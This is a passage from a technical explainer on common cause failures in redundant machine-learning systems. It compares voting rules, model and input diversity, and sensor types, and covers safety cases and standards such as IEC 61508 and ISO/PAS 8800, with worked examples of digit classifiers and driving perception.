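Tests and investigations may not settle why two models agreed on a wrong answer, but engineers still have to decide what to change. Most remedies for coincidences do little about common cause failures, so the choice of remedy depends on which occurs more often in the system.

### The remedies compared

The three digit classifiers from the earlier example are each wrong on 1% of images. With ten classes and a 2-out-of-3 vote, coincidences produce about 33 wrong majorities per million images, and shared causes produce about 500 if β is 5%. The table estimates what each change would do to those numbers:

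| Change | Wrong labels by coincidence | Wrong labels from shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 500 |
| Halve the errors that have separate causes | 8 | 500 |
| Require all three models to agree | 0.01 | 500 |
| Use five models and require three to agree | 0.1 | 500 |
| Use 100 classes instead of ten | 3 | 500 |
| Remove the causes of half the shared failures | 33 | 250 |
| Add an unlike check that catches 90% of wrong labels | 3 | 50 |

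Lower error rates, stricter voting rules, more voters and finer classes make separate errors less likely to land on the same label, but they do nothing about a cause that gives every model the same wrong label. (The row for five models assumes that the shared cause reaches the two added models.) Extra classes help only if the errors spread over them, and extra voters make a wrong result more likely on inputs that most models misread.

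Engineers can deal with a shared cause by removing either the root cause or the coupling factor. If an annotator has labelled closed-top fours as nines, correcting the labels fixes all three models. Giving each model a dataset labelled by a different annotator leaves one model wrong, but the other two can outvote it. The second approach also protects against labelling mistakes that nobody has found yet.

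### From a majority to unanimity

Requiring all three models to agree is an easy change to make, because it needs no new models or data. Per million images, it has these effects:

| | 2-out-of-3 | 3-out-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels by coincidence | 33 | 0.01 |
| Wrong labels from shared causes | 500 | 500 |
| Rejected images | 265 | 29,700 |

Three independent models give the same wrong label with probability 0.01³ × (1/9)², or about once in 81 million images. But the system now rejects an image almost every time any model errs, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. The 2-out-of-3 vote would have labeled nearly all of the additional rejected images correctly.

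If coincidences were the only problem, the stricter vote would prevent almost all wrong outputs, but it would add about 900 rejections for each one it prevented. With shared causes included, wrong outputs fall only from 533 to 500. At the sorting centre that reads ten million digits a day, people would have to read about 297,000 rejected digits instead of 2,650, and about 5,000 wrong digits would still get through.

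Requiring unanimity helps with some common cause failures. If only two of the three models learned from the mislabelled fours, they would outvote the correct one in a 2-out-of-3 vote, but a system that required unanimity would reject the image. Requiring unanimity also helps when a smeared lens leaves too little information to classify the image reliably, because the models' outputs may then differ.

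### Adding an unlike check

An unlike check tests the answer in a way that doesn't share the models' weaknesses. For example, a sorting centre could check whether the digits form a real postcode in the town written beside them. The check can be much simpler than the models because it only has to detect an error.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a design for autonomous systems in which a verifiable safety layer works beside a machine-learning layer. Its safety proof assumes that the safety layer never produces a fault within its verified domain. The safety layer can also use information from machine learning, and the proof still holds if that information comes from functions independent of the one being protected. Without that independence, sharing information could introduce a new coupling factor.

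### Model diversity and input diversity

Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, distinguished two ways of making channels differ. *Model diversity* comes from using different models, and *input diversity* comes from giving them different inputs from the same scene, such as images from two cameras. Machida defined a measure for each, and lower values mean more diversity:

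- **Error overlap:** the number of inputs that both models get wrong, divided by the number that the more accurate model gets wrong.
- **Repeat rate:** the probability that a model that is wrong about one image will also be wrong about a second image of the same scene.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of images, with an error overlap of 0.5 and a repeat rate of 0.4. Counting a failure only when both answers are wrong, Machida's approach gives these results:

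- **Two models, one image:** both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%.
- **One model, two images:** both answers are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%.
- **Two models, two images:** the first model fails on its image 20% of the time. In 40% of those cases, the second image would also have defeated the first model, and the second model fails on half of such images. In the other 60%, the second model fails on only 12.5%. The total is 0.2 × (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.125), or 5.5%.

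Independent errors would give 4%. Using both kinds of diversity isn't always best, however. If the two models never failed on the same image, they would never fail together when sharing an image, but would do so about 3% of the time when given separate images.

Each kind of diversity addresses different coupling factors. A second camera protects against a smeared lens but not mislabelled training data, while a model trained on separately labelled data does the reverse.

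Input diversity can take little effort to add. The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System* reports a small test on 980 images of handwritten zeros. Three different models were all wrong on only two images. A single network that was given three versions of each image (the original, one with added noise and one slightly rotated) got all three versions wrong for only one image. Both counts assume that the system can pick out the right answer whenever at least one of the three outputs is correct. A majority vote would fail more often.

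### What separate data and architectures achieved in 2021

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) ran an early test of how far diversity reduces shared errors in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten letters or the objects in CIFAR-10. The networks in each pair had either the same or different training data, architectures and initialisation methods.

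| | Error correlation (ρ) | Average accuracy | Both networks wrong (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, all three the same | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| Letters, all three different | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% |
| CIFAR-10, all three the same | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, all three different | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

Changing the architecture or starting values made almost no difference, so nearly all of the reduction in correlation came from separate training data. But the networks with separate data were less accurate. The last column estimates joint failures using the formula for correlated errors, assuming that both networks in a pair were equally accurate. By that estimate, diversity did not reduce joint failures on letters and increased them on CIFAR-10.

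Gottschalk and colleagues then trained two letter-reading networks together, penalising each for favouring the other's wrong answers. Strong penalties brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty left the correlation at about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. When they trained five networks with a strong penalty, one network's accuracy fell to 39%.

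Giving the networks different inputs reduced the correlation more. When five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, their errors had an average correlation below 0.3, even without a penalty. The individual networks were again less accurate. The researchers caution that the result does not apply directly to physically different sensors.

These networks were tiny by today's standards, with only two or three convolutional layers. But the experiments, like the later results from Gorbett and colleagues, show that a lower ρ does not necessarily mean fewer joint failures.

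### Why correlation matters for test mileage

The experiments were part of an argument about whether redundancy could make self-driving cars practical to test. In the best case that Gottschalk and colleagues considered, the calculation goes as follows:

1. An average human driver in Germany causes at most about one fatal accident per 250 million km.
2. A perception system should cause at most one-twentieth as many, or one per 5 billion km. This assumes that people want automated cars to be ten times safer than human drivers and that perception may account for half of the remaining risk.
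3. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this directly takes 15 billion km without a fatal accident. With one labelled image every 10 metres, that is 1.5 trillion images.
4. If the system has two independent channels and fails only when both do, each channel may fail once in about 70,000 km, because 70,000 squared is about 5 billion. Testing both channels then takes only about 52 million images.
5. If the channels' errors have a correlation of 0.01, the joint failure rate is about one-hundredth of each channel's own rate. Each channel may then fail only once in 50 million km, and the number of images rises to 36.9 billion.

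A correlation of 0.01 therefore multiplies the required testing by about 700, and the lowest correlations in the experiments were far higher than 0.01. Engineers also can't assume that the correlation is small enough. Demonstrating it would take about as many images as testing the whole system directly, because the uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests.

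No later method has removed this problem. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to reduce test driving and found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all of them. They concluded that none could fully replace road tests.

### Newer results from perception systems

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested object detectors in a driving simulator. They started with one model and one camera, then added either cameras or models. They counted how often every channel was wrong about the same object, including by reporting one that wasn't there. This corresponds to the all-wrong rate, w. They also scored each system's combined output by mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

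| | All channels wrong | Score, majority vote | Score, unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one camera | 19% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| One model, five cameras | 10% | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Five models, one camera | 4% | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Both kinds of diversity made it much more likely that at least one channel was right, but voting captured little of that benefit. With five cameras, the vote did worse than the central camera alone. The side cameras were up to 60 cm away, and the test scored them on the objects visible from the centre, some of which looked displaced or were hidden from the side. With five models, the vote did better than the starting model but worse than the best single model, which scored 0.59.

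Unanimity is also a poor safeguard for a detector, because a system that discards an object when one model misses it acts as if the road were clear. A digit reader, by contrast, can refer a rejected image to a person.

Similar models generally shared more errors. In pairs of detectors from the YOLO family, both models were wrong about 15% of the time, compared with 7% for the best pair, FCOS and SSD. But SSD and one of the YOLO models were also both wrong about 15% of the time, so different designs did not guarantee different errors. The same is true of language models from different families.

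*Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (Wen, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar overlap on photographs of German traffic signs. It compared three networks with different architectures in pairs. On average, the less accurate network in a pair shared 44% of its errors with the other. If the errors had been independent, it would have shared about 5%.

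Wen and colleagues used these results in a mathematical model of a system that faults and attacks gradually corrupt and regular restarts repair. Two networks were more reliable than three with a 2-out-of-3 vote (96.7% compared with 95.3%). This is mainly because the two-network system can skip a decision when its networks disagree, and they count a skipped decision as safe. A car that has to act on every image would not have this advantage.

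### Different kinds of sensor

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) differ more than two cameras do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argued that some pairs of sensors make uncorrelated errors. For example, bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it may make a camera miss an object and lidar report one that isn't there. Comparing their outputs can reveal these errors because they differ, even though fog caused both.

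This argument covers how the sensors respond to the road, but channels can have other things in common. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how software can freeze or delay data before the system combines it, and how weather and worn or misaligned parts can together cause faults that may look like ordinary clutter. A system that simply combines the sensors' data may then accept the faulty readings as real objects.

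Counting sensors is a poor way to judge redundancy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends checking which capabilities and failure conditions the sensors cover. A camera and a radar may both detect a truck in fog, but only the camera can read a sign, so the car has no redundancy for that task.

### Separating the evidence

Language models that approve or reject actions often rely on the same documents or monitoring data. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) simulated what happens when that evidence is wrong. One example task is a proposal to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring tool wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, while network records and the database's log show that people are.

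In the simulation, three reviewers voted on unsafe proposals after a fault had corrupted one source of evidence. The table gives the percentage of these proposals that they approved:

| | 2-out-of-3 | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

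Separating the evidence prevented most unsafe approvals, while changing the model names made almost no difference. Separating the evidence also increased disagreement among the reviewers from 26% to about 91% of cases, which could alert an operator to the fault. Adding reviewers who used the same evidence did not help. Groups of one to seven approved 96% to 100% of unsafe proposals by majority vote.

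These results come from a simulation, not from real language models. Each "reviewer" was a random draw with a preset chance of accepting the bad evidence, so the simulation could not show whether different models would notice different problems. The researchers also left out faults shared by every copy of a model. Including them would have made the third row look worse. The researchers have published 120 tasks for testing real models.

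The simulation is more useful for illustrating a method, in which He and Yu count the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If the reviewers share evidence, the count is one, however many reviewers there are. With three separate sources, it is two under a 2-out-of-3 vote and three under unanimity. They prove that adding reviewers without raising the number of required approvals can never increase the count. Overlooking a dependency would make the count too high, so they recommend treating unknown connections as shared.

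### What a safety argument should record

A safety argument, or safety case, explains why a system is safe enough and gives the evidence for each claim. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around such a document. For redundant models, the argument should contain at least four things:

1. A list of the coupling factors between the channels.
2. Evidence about how well the design controls each one.
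3. A measured joint failure rate.
4. A reserve for causes that nobody has identified.

For the digit classifiers, the first two might look like this:

| Coupling factor | Possible evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Different people labelled each dataset, and others rechecked a sample | The annotators share a misconception |
| Base model | Suppliers' records show separate origins | A supplier used another model's outputs without disclosing it |
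| Camera | Tests with a dirty lens show that the system rejects blurred images | A smear turns one clear digit into another |
| Computer | The models run on separate machines | Both machines have the same design flaw |

The evidence should address the specific coupling factor. The fact that the models come from three companies is weak evidence that they don't share data. A low similarity score is not enough either, because choosing dissimilar language models reduced wrong majorities only slightly in Tieman and Markou's study.

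The joint failure rate should come from testing the channels together under the system's voting rule. Multiplying their separate error rates assumes the independence that the argument is supposed to establish. The argument should also allow for the size of the test. If the voted label is wrong on 5 of 10,000 test images, the measured rate is 500 per million, but the 95% upper bound is about 1,050 per million.

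If engineers trace four of those five failures to wrong training labels, correct the labels and retrain the models, they need to test the new models on new images. They cannot subtract four from the failure count, because retraining may have introduced new errors.

The reserve covers shared causes that did not appear in the test, such as a new kind of pen. There is no established way to calculate it for trained models. The hardware checklists in IEC 61508-6 offer a precedent, since even a perfect score leaves β at 0.5% for a pair of electronic logic units. For classifiers that are wrong on 1% of images, this β would mean 50 shared failures per million images, more than the 33 expected from coincidence. An engineer who used the 0.5% figure would have to justify it, because it was not designed for classifiers.

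### What the standards cover

Several standards apply to redundant machine learning, and some of them are changing:

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Second edition in force; third expected in early 2027 | General functional safety |
| ISO 26262 | In force | Malfunctions of electronics in road vehicles, including dependent failures |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | AI in road vehicles |
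| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | Report on functional safety and AI |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Requirements for functional safety and AI |

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives the expected date for IEC 61508. According to IEC (2026), voting on the third edition of Part 2 closed on 13 November 2026, and the new text adds requirements on common cause failures. A draft from IEC (2025) puts these requirements in a normative annex, so a system must meet them to comply. The annex covers how common cause failures spread through an architecture and lists events that may start them. The β checklists in Part 6 are only guidance.

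In cars, two documents can apply to one redundant system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI models, while ISO 26262 covers the complete function and any components that are not AI models. If three classifiers share training data and a conventional program that crops their images, the data falls under ISO/PAS 8800 and the program under ISO 26262, and an analysis of common causes has to include both.

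A third standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a driving function works as designed but its design or sensors are inadequate for the situation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as a complement to the other two. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 adds a safety lifecycle for AI that includes checking the quality and coverage of training and test data.

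ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set a limit on how often a car's models may fail together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the standard assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that existing standards don't provide that translation for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

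ISO/IEC TS 22440 will apply beyond cars. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's mistakes. These conventional functions resemble the unlike check. Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The earlier report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers the same two uses of AI but provides information rather than requirements.

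### The cost of misdiagnosis

Suppose the three digit classifiers produce 533 wrong majorities per million images, 500 of them from shared causes, but an engineer assumes they are all coincidences. The engineer switches to a unanimous vote, which makes coincidences about 2,700 times rarer, and so expects about 0.2 wrong outputs per million. The actual rate is still about 500 per million, or 2,500 times the figure in the safety argument. The sorting centre would expect two wrong digits a day and get about 5,000, even after paying people to read hundreds of thousands of rejected digits.

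This mistake can go unnoticed for a long time because unanimous wrong answers trigger no alarm, and the frequent rejections may make it look as if the stricter vote is catching most errors.

The opposite mistake wastes money and can also make the system less safe. Suppose three yes-or-no classifiers are each wrong on 10% of inputs. By the earlier estimates, coincidences cause about 28,000 wrong majority votes per million inputs, and shared causes produce about 5,000 if β is 5%. An engineer who blames shared causes for all of these errors might pay for separate datasets, cameras and development teams. Even if this eliminated every shared failure, the vote would still be wrong on about 28,000 inputs per million. Halving each model's error rate instead would reduce the coincidental errors to about 7,000.

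Separate datasets may also leave each model with less training data. If the redesign raised each model's error rate from 10% to 12%, coincidental errors alone would produce about 40,000 wrong majorities per million, more than the original total of 33,000.

When the diagnosis is uncertain, an engineer can guard against the first mistake by assuming in the reliability estimate that a stricter vote will not prevent the unexplained failures. The engineer can guard against the second by trying a small change before a redesign, such as correcting a suspect group of labels and retraining one model to see whether its errors disappear.
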